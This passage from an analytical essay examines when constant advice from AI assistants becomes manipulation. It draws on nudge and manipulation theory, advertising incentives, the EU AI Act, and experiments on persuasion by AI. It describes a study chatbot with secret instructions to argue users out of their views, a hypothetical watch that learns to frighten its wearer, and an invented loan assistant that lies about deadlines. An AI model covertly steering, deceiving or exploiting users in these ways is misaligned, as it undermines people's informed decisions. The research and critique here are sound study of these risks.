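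Signalling that help is available, for example with a small light, suits work that an interruption could spoil. One participant felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when SpotMe responded while they were still forming a thought. A light would have let them finish first.

An advice system should stay silent when little is at stake, when the evidence that the user needs help is weak, or when the user wants to do something alone. Users could still let it warn them about serious mistakes, as the participant who chose silence wanted to do.

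These recommendations depend on the user noticing signals, understanding questions and reading reports. The patient with mild cognitive impairment may not reliably do any of these. That is a reason to let her assistant do more, but it also makes her less likely to catch its mistakes. The assistant could handle a few agreed matters and report to someone she has chosen, such as her daughter. Her daughter could then notice that the dietitian was missing from the summary, but she would also learn things about her mother's health that her mother might have preferred to keep private.

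## When does constant advice become manipulation?

An assistant that only makes suggestions leaves the decision to its user, but the way it presents them can largely determine what the user decides. A person or a program must choose which facts to mention, how to order the options and when to speak. Philosophers disagree about when such choices turn advice into manipulation.

The table gives invented examples. A company sells a watch that is meant to get its wearers to bed earlier, and Maya wears one.

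| Kind of influence | What the watch does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion: offering reasons the person can examine | Shows Maya that she ran more slowly after each of her last four short nights |
| Nudge: presenting options differently, without removing any or changing incentives much | Dims her phone at 10:30 p.m. unless she changes the setting |
| Hypernudge: a nudge that is personalised and continually updated | Learns that she gives in most often just as an episode ends, and adjusts the timing and wording every night |
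| Manipulation: hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Detects that she worries about her heart, and shows her an odd but harmless pulse reading at bedtime so that she stops watching and lies down |

If the watch locked her phone at 10:30, that would be coercion. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes the usual scheme in bioethics, which has only three categories: rational persuasion, coercion, and manipulation for everything in between. Under that scheme, the dimmed screen and the frightening pulse reading both count as manipulation, so it is too crude to help a designer much.

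### Influence the person cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as influencing someone's decision intentionally and covertly by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected them. The weaknesses may be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as debt or a particular fear.

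Lying is one way to do this, but Maya's pulse reading is accurate. She just doesn't know why she is seeing it now. Susser and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. An advertisement on a health website with a doctor's contact details informs people who are looking for a doctor. Even with the same wording, it is manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertisement is shown to people suspected of having depression only at the hours when they feel worst.

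On this account, manipulation harms the process of deciding, so it does some harm even when the result is good. Maya sleeps better, but she is wrong about why she went to bed. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could justify manipulation, for instance if it were the only way to save someone's life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. This seems right about a single evening, since Maya still runs her own life after one needless fright. It is less reassuring about a watch that could frighten her every night for ten years. Frightening her may also wrong her even if she remains autonomous.

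The word "intentionally" causes another difficulty. Suppose nobody at the company decided to frighten anyone. Engineers trained the software to get people to bed earlier, and it learned that alarming readings worked. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to judge influence that can't be traced to an identifiable human intention, and *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about social robots, accepts that manipulation can be an unintended by-product of long personalised interaction. The effect on Maya is the same whether or not anyone intended it. The lack of intention does make the company less to blame, but only until its staff find out what the software is doing and choose to leave it running.

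### The hypernudge

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who coined the term, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both leave drivers free to do as they like. But a speed hump never changes, and it slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps uses live data on the car and the traffic to work out a new route whenever the driver ignores a suggestion.

Yeung describes three feedback loops, which also apply to Maya's watch. First, the system adjusts what the person sees as their behaviour and surroundings change, so if a reminder fails on Monday, the system words it differently on Tuesday. Second, data go back to the company, which can store and reuse them for other purposes. Third, the system responds to trends across the whole population, so it may try a message on Maya that worked on a million other wearers. A change to an algorithm can also affect millions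 of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

A hypernudge need not be manipulative. Most drivers know that Google Maps is suggesting a quick route, and they want one. The term describes how a system exerts influence and does not imply that the influence is hidden or exploits a weakness. Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful", but she argues this from how they work and does not measure their effects.

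### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The standard example of a nudge comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea in 2008. A cafeteria manager who wants customers to eat better puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because it is meant to work without customers noticing. They don't object to nutrition labels, which encourage people to stop and think.

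Yeung imagines that the manager puts up a sign at the entrance, explaining that the healthier food is more prominent to encourage customers to choose it. She thinks the sign might remove the objection but would probably weaken the nudge. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark".

Whether the sign would weaken the nudge depends on why people take the fruit. If they take it because they aren't thinking, the sign may well make them think. But if they are in a hurry and the fruit is closest, they could read the sign and still take it. In that case, the arrangement would not be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, even if it changed what many people ate. That seems right, because customers know what the manager is doing and can reach past the fruit for the cake.

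Suppose an assistant tells its user that, because guilt works on him, it will mention his mother's disappointment every evening until he books a flight home. He knows what it is doing, and after a week he books the flight. Many people would call this manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide a strategy, but this assistant hid nothing. The case better fits a rival definition, which counts any influence that bypasses a person's reason as manipulation. Influence does not seem to have to be hidden for people to reasonably object to it, even if "pressure" is a better word for some such influence. Openness still matters a great deal in practice, because a user who knows what an assistant is doing can switch it off.

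A vague disclosure would not give him that chance. Susser and colleagues say that people can neutralise manipulation only if they understand who is manipulating them, how, and why. Maya would learn none of this from a line in the terms of service about "personalised reminders to support better sleep". Yeung adds that consent to data processing does not cover deception, which requires specific consent. Someone who is always late might sensibly give that consent by asking an assistant to show every appointment as ten minutes earlier than it is.

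### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges on two grounds. First, no way of presenting a choice is neutral. A cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere, and may as well arrange it for the customers' benefit. Second, customers remain free to refuse the nudge, because they can still buy cake at the same price.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, sets out the reply that this freedom is minimal if the nudge works by bypassing the person's deliberation. People can refuse a nudge only if they stop to consider it, and this kind works when they don't. Their acceptance is then "blind" and is weak evidence of what they value. Lara thinks AI assistants make this worse, because they can keep adjusting to a person's past behaviour by means too complex for anyone to inspect.

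Lara does not object to nudges that make people more reflective, such as advice to wait before acting. If the moral AI suggested leaving an angry email until the morning, its user would have more time to reason. Lara contrasts this with a proposal for companion robots that would use encouragement and disapproval to make people's attitudes fit the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. Those robots would push people towards a conclusion that might be correct, but people would not have reached it by thinking about justice.

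The claim that framing is unavoidable is also weaker for an assistant than for a cafeteria. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, but an assistant can say nothing, and its designers don't have to make it wait until the user is tired. When it does speak, it has to put something first, but it could let the user choose the order, such as cheapest first. Lara's reply matters less when the stakes are low, though. Drivers who follow Google Maps have already chosen the destination, and few want to deliberate over every turn.

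### Freedom within influence

Both sides in that dispute treat influence as something that might reduce freedom. Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, argues that no one can live free from technology's influence, because all technology shapes what people do. Even wide roads make drivers more likely to speed. Drawing on Michel Foucault, he holds that freedom lies instead in how people relate to the forces that shape them. People can examine those forces, adjust to them or redirect them.

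Verbeek's best example is a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg of a system that prevented cars from exceeding the local speed limit. Although this was coercion rather than a nudge, most drivers came to like it. They developed a calmer style of driving, which they found comfortable. In his view, they gave up some independence from outside control but gained a different kind of freedom.

Verbeek holds designers responsible for the standards they build into their products, which may do harm even when the designers' intentions are good. The FoodPhone, for example, had people with obesity photograph everything they ate and send in the pictures for a calorie count. He warns that it could aggravate an eating disorder by focusing the person's attention on food, and could make dinner with friends awkward.

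His argument shows that "technology influenced her" is not a complaint in itself. It is a weaker defence of hidden influence, because people can't work out a relation to something they don't know about. Verbeek himself says that people need to understand how a particular technology shapes their intentions, not just be generally aware of being influenced. The Tilburg drivers had that understanding because they felt the limiter whenever they tried to speed, but Maya doesn't have it. It also isn't enough that people end up content, because someone whose habits have changed without their knowledge may be content too.

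### What constant monitoring adds

Advertisers and cafeteria managers used these techniques long before anyone wore a sensor. They are more worrying in an always-on system because it can choose when to use them. According to Susser and colleagues, when Uber drivers tried to leave the app, Uber reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal rather than asking them to work longer hours. The reminder is true and the driver can see it, but it works mostly because it arrives when the driver has almost stopped for the night.

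The system may also detect what state the person is in. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Susser and colleagues note that Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. Facebook had to infer moods from posts and pictures, but a watch can also measure sleep and pulse, and an assistant with access to an inbox may detect that its owner has just lost a job.

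Omissions are the hardest part of advice for a user to check. Yeung points out that people who search the web rarely look beyond the first page or two of results, though the other pages are available. An assistant that recommends a single vacuum cleaner gives the user no other options to look at. Even if everything it says about the machine is true, the user has no way to notice a cheaper one that it never mentioned. Unasked advice makes this worse, because someone who asks for a recommendation has at least thought about what they need and may have a price in mind.

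All of this becomes more effective over time. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, the risk of manipulation is greatest in long-term use, where personalised influence builds up and the system takes the person's responses as confirmation of what it had assumed about them. Susser and colleagues observe that people also stop noticing familiar devices, much as Crutzen feared they would with ambient intelligence, so influence can become hidden even if no one tries to hide it.

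### Influences no user can trace

A company that doesn't want to manipulate anyone will still shape the advice its product gives. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no moral assistant can be fully personalised, because other people's values enter its design in ways that "no user could fully reconstruct". Designers, their employers and the bodies that write technical standards make choices that affect the advice, and most users never learn about these choices.

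A moral assistant has to list options in some order, and even this seemingly trivial choice affects how people reason about them. It also has to include some options and leave out others, and O'Neill and colleagues worry that this might narrow the range of actions a person considers. The moral AI's list of values could have the same effect. If the list left out religious duty, devout users could set every weight with care and still get advice that ignored what matters most to them.

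An assistant might also unintentionally change its users' values or keep them from changing. Someone who argues with friends about eating meat may change their mind over the years, but an assistant that keeps advising them by their present values could make that less likely. O'Neill and colleagues think it highly probable that such a system would promote values other than the user's own, and that the user would be unable to tell how.

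Little of this is manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because nobody intends it. Friends, parents and newspapers also influence people in ways they can't reconstruct, but people usually hear from several friends who disagree with one another, and they know roughly what each is like. A single assistant that advises millions of people on everything has no such competing advisers. O'Neill and colleagues also expect deliberate interference, because people with an agenda who build such systems will have a reason to design them to steer users' choices.

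### Who pays the adviser?

The most common agenda is to make money. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge serves the person if it is prompted by vital signs that suggest a health risk, but it may exploit them if it is mainly meant to meet an insurer's requirements. Standing up might be good for them in either case. The problem arises when the insurer's interests diverge from theirs, because the message is the same and they can't tell from it that this has happened.

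OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company describes advertising as one pillar of its business, which helps pay for the free version. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, OpenAI tells advertisers that they can reach people "as they explore, compare and decide what to buy".

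ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this happens separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies. If the separation holds, advertisers can pay to appear beside an answer but not to change it. This is an important protection, and it makes advertisements easier to recognise as such. But advertisers can still benefit from what users have just confided and reach them as they are making a decision.

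A billion dollars a year, divided among the more than one billion people who used ChatGPT each week in August, is less than a dollar each, while a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. So for now, OpenAI has far more to gain from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user advertisements. Subscriptions give the company a reason to please its customers, but also to make them feel they can't manage without the product.

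Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Its promise to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems limits where the data go, but doesn't guarantee that advertisers will never influence what Muse recommends.

Payment can also affect how often an assistant speaks. In the version of the invented 160-check day where wanted help gained the user 5 points and a false alarm lost them 3, the assistant stayed silent because the chance that an offer would be welcome was below the 37.5% threshold. Suppose the provider now earns the equivalent of 1 point from every offer, welcome or not, and adds this to the calculation. The threshold falls to (3 − 1)/8, or 25%, which is below the 32% of offers that the user would welcome. The assistant then makes about 22 offers a day, gaining the provider about 22 points and losing the user about 10. No single offer would look suspicious, and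 many would be useful.

A provider that earns a share of purchases also has a reason to influence what the assistant recommends. London and colleagues imagine an older person who relies on an assistant to order groceries, but the assistant buys only from companies that have a deal with its manufacturer. The person might eat less well and enjoy their food less, without learning that other products were available.

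### A duty of loyalty

London and colleagues would place a fiduciary duty, or duty of loyalty, on providers, requiring them to put the user's interests first, as doctors do. Their reasons are that the user has difficulty supervising the assistant, that it handles sensitive parts of the user's life, and that relying on it leaves the user open to harm. They doubt that a provider in this position may use the user's data for its own business purposes, as the makers of ordinary assistants do.

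They wrote about older adults whose memory is failing, but some of their reasons apply more widely. Anyone who connects an inbox, a calendar and health records to an assistant has handed over sensitive information, and if O'Neill and colleagues are right, nobody can fully check what the assistant does with it. How much people depend on an assistant varies more. Someone who uses one to find a cheaper television could easily do without it, so a weaker duty, such as disclosing commissions, might be enough.

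A strict duty would rule out the grocery deal, at least if it affected what the assistant ordered. The duty would be hard to enforce, because each customer sees only one set of recommendations. An outside auditor could do better by running the same thousand shopping lists with the commercial deals switched on and off and comparing the orders. Assistants that earn nothing from advertisers or shops would also need another source of money. If users had to pay, those who could not afford it might be left with assistants that put commercial deals ahead of their interests.

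A fiduciary duty of loyalty also addresses only half of the complaint about manipulation. Yeung separates the objection that a nudge serves a bad motive from the objection that it deceives, and the duty covers only the first. A watch that acted only for the sake of Maya's health might still frighten her into going to bed, so the duty would have to cover methods too.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. A system breaches the ban only if it meets every element in the table. The second column describes the watch when it only shows Maya how short nights affect her running, and the third describes an invented assistant that sells loans.

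| Element of the ban | Sleep advice | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it | Yes | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Yes: it waits until the user is exhausted, then falsely claims that an offer expires in ten minutes |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | No | Yes: the user has no time to compare interest rates |
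| The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No: she may go to bed earlier, but after an informed decision | Yes: the user borrows |
| The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | No | Yes: the user can no longer pay the rent |

An ordinary advice system is unlikely to breach this. Most nudges would not meet the second or third element, and most everyday manipulation would not meet the last. The frightening pulse reading is probably a manipulative technique and may well impair Maya's ability to decide, but the result is a good night's sleep. If the fright made her anxiety much worse, it could be a breach. The grocery deal would probably not be a breach either, unless the restricted choice seriously damaged the person's health or finances.

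The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. It also states that the provider need not have intended the harm. That matters for software that learns its methods by trial and error, although one could still argue that a technique nobody chose was not used "purposefully". The phrase "aim or effect" does not settle this, because it applies to the distortion of behaviour and not to the technique.

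A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. This ban might also cover the loan assistant if the user was already poor. For smaller losses, people have to rely on EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices even if they don't cause significant harm.

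A company that breaches the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To impose such a fine under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to show that the system's technique caused the person's decision. A borrower, for example, may sincerely believe that taking a loan was their own idea, so the best evidence would probably be the company's records of which messages it tried, on whom, and at what time of night.

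## How much does repeated advice change people?

A borrower who believes a loan was their own idea has no way to check, because they can't see what they would have done without the assistant's messages. Researchers can estimate the advice's effect by giving it to people chosen at random, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups then believe or do. They can also ask people whether the advice affected them and compare the answers with the results.

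### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the closest test so far of hidden influence over a long period. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

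For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this only in passing, at most once per conversation, and when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or savings. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

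| Change in the direction of the argument | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| On a five-point opinion scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| In support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden arguments' effect on the opinion scale was only just distinguishable from zero, and the change of 1 percentage point could easily be chance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at any point and no clear sign of one building up. Velez and colleagues still caution that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

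Most people received very little persuasion over the eight weeks. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. On average, people had 3.0 such conversations if their chatbot argued for basic income and 1.8 if it argued against it. The sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

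The scarcity of persuasive conversations only partly explains the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Passing remarks may be weak at changing opinions. However, even the people with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the experiment can't show what effect fifty would have.

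The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while some of the hidden remarks were weeks old by the final survey. The hidden arguments had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make them in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the last week. These people chose what to talk about, so they may differ from the rest in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if the effect fades within days.

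Open persuasion fades too, though more slowly. In an earlier test with the same chatbot, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with it. A version that presented social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and the difference had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also reports effects lasting up to 21 days. In that study, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs, but the researchers found no evidence that an AI on their side made them more confident.

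On five-point scales, users in the first group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased than people who received no persuasion. They trusted it and used it about as much as the others did, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Everyone knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary customers might notice the persuasion less. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted larger effects would have to use more forceful persuasion, which would be easier to detect.

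The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect hidden persuasion to be even less effective on more divisive issues. But they kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to be persuasive, whereas a determined company might.

The result does not contradict the many studies that have found AI highly persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Survey experiments like this measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often people would have one in daily life, which was the main obstacle for the hidden chatbot.

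### Moral advice and the people who took it

A single piece of advice can change people's moral judgements without them realising how much it has influenced them. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of its answers before asking about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Some participants judged whether to switch it to a track where it would kill one person, and others whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

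In both cases, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than people who had read an argument against it. The advice had almost the same influence whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", so telling people that the advice came from a machine gave them little protection.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Krügel and colleagues could check this because they had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups, which read different arguments, should have started with similar views. If participants had known what they would have thought on their own, both groups would have described roughly the same unaided judgements. Instead, these differed depending on the advice they had read, in most cases about as much as their actual judgements did. Only 67% thought the other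 participants would have reached the same judgement without advice.

The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it. They had planned this in advance, but it probably selected the most attentive readers, who may have been more influenced than people who skimmed. Participants were also judging whether to push a stranger off a bridge, a question on which few people have a settled view. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague has more at stake than they did and knows more about the case than the chatbot does, so advice may influence that person less.

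Later work suggests that this influence has limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. But decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

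Autocomplete is closer to unasked advice, because its suggestions appear without a request once someone starts typing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in their posts, which included some of its words, and also the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

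*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests and could press a key to accept them. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without help. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing, which shifted their opinions less.

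Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, therefore tested whether telling participants about the bias would reduce its influence. Weeks before the writing task, the researchers recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and neither message reduced the shift.

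This counts against disclosure as a remedy, but other results are more encouraging. Velez and colleagues cite one study in which people found chatbots less persuasive when they perceived political bias, and another in which a short lesson about AI helped people resist political persuasion. The results may differ because people can argue back in a conversation, while someone writing an essay is busy with their next sentence. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may need to appear alongside the biased suggestion.

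On a five-point scale, the writing assistants shifted opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of the hidden chatbot did, even though most people noticed no bias. This hidden influence was strong because people had to write about the subject and saw suggestions on it throughout. An assistant that drafts replies all day would have plenty of chances to suggest words, but few emails are about contested issues like fracking. Dolan also notes that the experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have worn off within days.

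### Prompts to get up and walk

Advice might change people's behaviour as well as the opinions they give in surveys. Health researchers have tested whether unasked prompts do this, using micro-randomised trials. Several times a day, software randomly either sends a prompt or sends nothing, and a sensor measures what the person does next. Researchers can then repeatedly compare the same person's behaviour with and without a prompt.

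*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) describes a 42-day trial of HeartSteps, a phone app for adults who were not very active. The app had a 60% chance of suggesting activity at each of five moments a day, and 37 people completed the trial. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, 93 students used the DIAMANTE app, which sent motivational messages and feedback on their steps. A larger trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, sent notifications about exercise or salt to patients with high blood pressure.

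| Trial | Usual length | Prompts | Effect on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 42 days | About 3 a day | More steps in the next 30 minutes after suggestions to walk, but less so over time |
| DIAMANTE | 6 weeks | Daily texts, with some days left out at random | 729 more steps a day at first, then fewer |
| High blood pressure | About 170 days | Just under 1 a day, half of them about activity | No detectable change in the next 60 minutes |

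In HeartSteps, suggestions to go for a walk clearly increased the number of steps people took, but suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had a smaller effect that could have been chance. The response to walking suggestions then declined. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity*, the plan for a later trial, suggests that this happens because people at first find a prompt more valuable than burdensome, but its value falls relative to the burden until it is hardly worth having. Over 42 days, HeartSteps would have sent someone about 126 suggestions, which is more reminders that walking is good for them than most people need.

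Sending fewer prompts may not be enough to prevent this. The blood pressure patients received less than one notification a day, but the activity notifications raised their step counts by only an estimated 1%, with a plausible range from a 2% decrease to a 4% increase. That average could hide an early benefit, since the trial ran for months and most of its data would come from after the novelty had worn off.

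These trials measure the immediate response to one prompt, which may not match the effect of the whole programme. Someone who takes a walk at noon because of a prompt may skip their usual evening walk. The app could also help people keep up a habit, which comparing single prompts would not detect. To find out whether a year of prompts makes people fitter, researchers would have to compare people who had the app with people who did not.

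### Acting on personal advice

People seem much more willing to act on advice they have sat down to discuss. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most talked about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

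That figure may overstate the chatbot's influence. The chatbot also gave tips to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed its advice. Some participants would have taken steps such as going to bed earlier or updating a CV without the advice. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on people's own reports, and participants may have wanted to seem cooperative.

People did not seem much more cautious about following advice on serious matters. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate did not clearly fall as the possible consequences grew. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The gain is small, but those details came only from a questionnaire, whereas an always-on assistant could have years of the user's email.

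The advice did not leave people better off. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal matter reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. By the follow-up, there was no difference. People who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

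Harmful advice does not explain the lack of benefit, because Luettgau and colleagues screened every message and blocked the 0.09% that were potentially harmful. But a general measure of well-being could easily miss a real benefit, such as a better job application that has not yet led to a job. The experiment also compared two kinds of chatbot conversation without including a group that had neither, so it can't show whether either was better than none.

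### Does influence build up?

An always-on assistant gives advice for months or years, so it matters whether each piece of advice makes the next more effective. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their stated willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. They also came to see it as more competent and to feel closer to it.

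Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot without memory to two personalised versions, one with access to earlier conversations and one given the user's answers to a long questionnaire. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions than from the one without memory, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The memory version had no earlier conversations to use at that point, so the instructions to personalise, rather than the personal data, may have caused the difference. The gap partly closed for the questionnaire version over the five days.

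The chatbots also affected people's attitudes to other advisers. After five days, users of the version with no memory and the version that remembered conversations were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Users of the questionnaire version did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the changes over the week may have come from taking part. Five days of use is also little evidence for predicting whom someone will turn to in a crisis.

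Repeated advice can affect what people see as well as whom they trust. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a slightly biased AI. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI made their own judgements more biased. The task was unfamiliar and participants answered in quick succession, and people may be harder to sway on questions they have thought about for years.

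The effect of repeated advice therefore seems to depend on what the system repeats. Akbulut and colleagues' participants had a new subject each day and could question the chatbot about it, while HeartSteps kept sending much the same suggestion. If this explains the difference, an assistant that comments on new events in someone's life might influence them for longer than a watch that recommends an earlier bedtime every evening. No one has yet compared the two kinds of advice over the same period.

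### Unnoticed and unwanted

People can be glad of an influence they didn't notice. Someone who reads ChatGPT's case against pushing the stranger may find it convincing, forget where it came from, and be happy with the view they now hold. But that influence would be hard to defend as guidance, because another person who asked the same question got the opposite advice by chance.

People also commonly get advice that they notice but don't want. HeartSteps users had joined a study about exercise, so they presumably wanted some encouragement at the start. By the end, they may not have wanted many of the prompts, which were still hard to miss. A company can fix this by sending fewer messages or letting people switch them off.

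It is harder to know what people wanted in the autocomplete experiments. Those who learned about the bias only after writing did not move back towards their old opinions. They may have thought the arguments were good, or they may have been unable to undo an effect they didn't believe had happened. To tell these apart, researchers would have to show people how much their opinions had changed and ask whether they wanted to keep the new ones. Their answers would help determine whether the influence was manipulative, which a change of opinion alone does not settle.

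### When the assistant speaks first

Most of these studies tested advice that people had requested or agreed to read. Luettgau's and Akbulut's participants discussed a subject, Krügel's read a transcript before answering a question, and Velez's chose what to talk about. Only the health prompts and the autocomplete suggestions came unasked, and even those went to people who had joined an exercise study or opened a writing tool.

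A proactive assistant could have more influence because it does not have to wait for the user to raise a subject. Velez and colleagues came across evidence of this by accident. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the hidden persuader had encountered the subject of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later, the share had reached 60%, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 11 weeks longer. An assistant that sends its own messages could raise a subject every morning.

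Unrequested advice could also have less influence, because people may resent or ignore it. In Harari and Amir's experiments, workers who found unasked help threatening were less willing to accept it, and people's response to walking prompts faded within weeks. Attempts to persuade would also be much easier to detect if an assistant brought up basic income every morning than if it mentioned it twice in two months.

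The experiments also cover few of the decisions that assistants like Muse and Dots advise on, such as which hotel to book or which message to answer first. People usually have weaker opinions about hotels than about politics, so a suggestion may influence them more, and they may never look at the alternatives. The companies could measure this effect by randomly withholding some suggestions, as HeartSteps did, and comparing what people buy with and without them.

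## Does constant advice weaken people's own judgement?

A person who consults a good adviser about every quarrel, purchase and awkward email may choose well for years and still become worse at choosing without the adviser. The philosophers who proposed moral advisers, by contrast, think such help would strengthen people's judgement and make them more autonomous.

### How advice could strengthen autonomy

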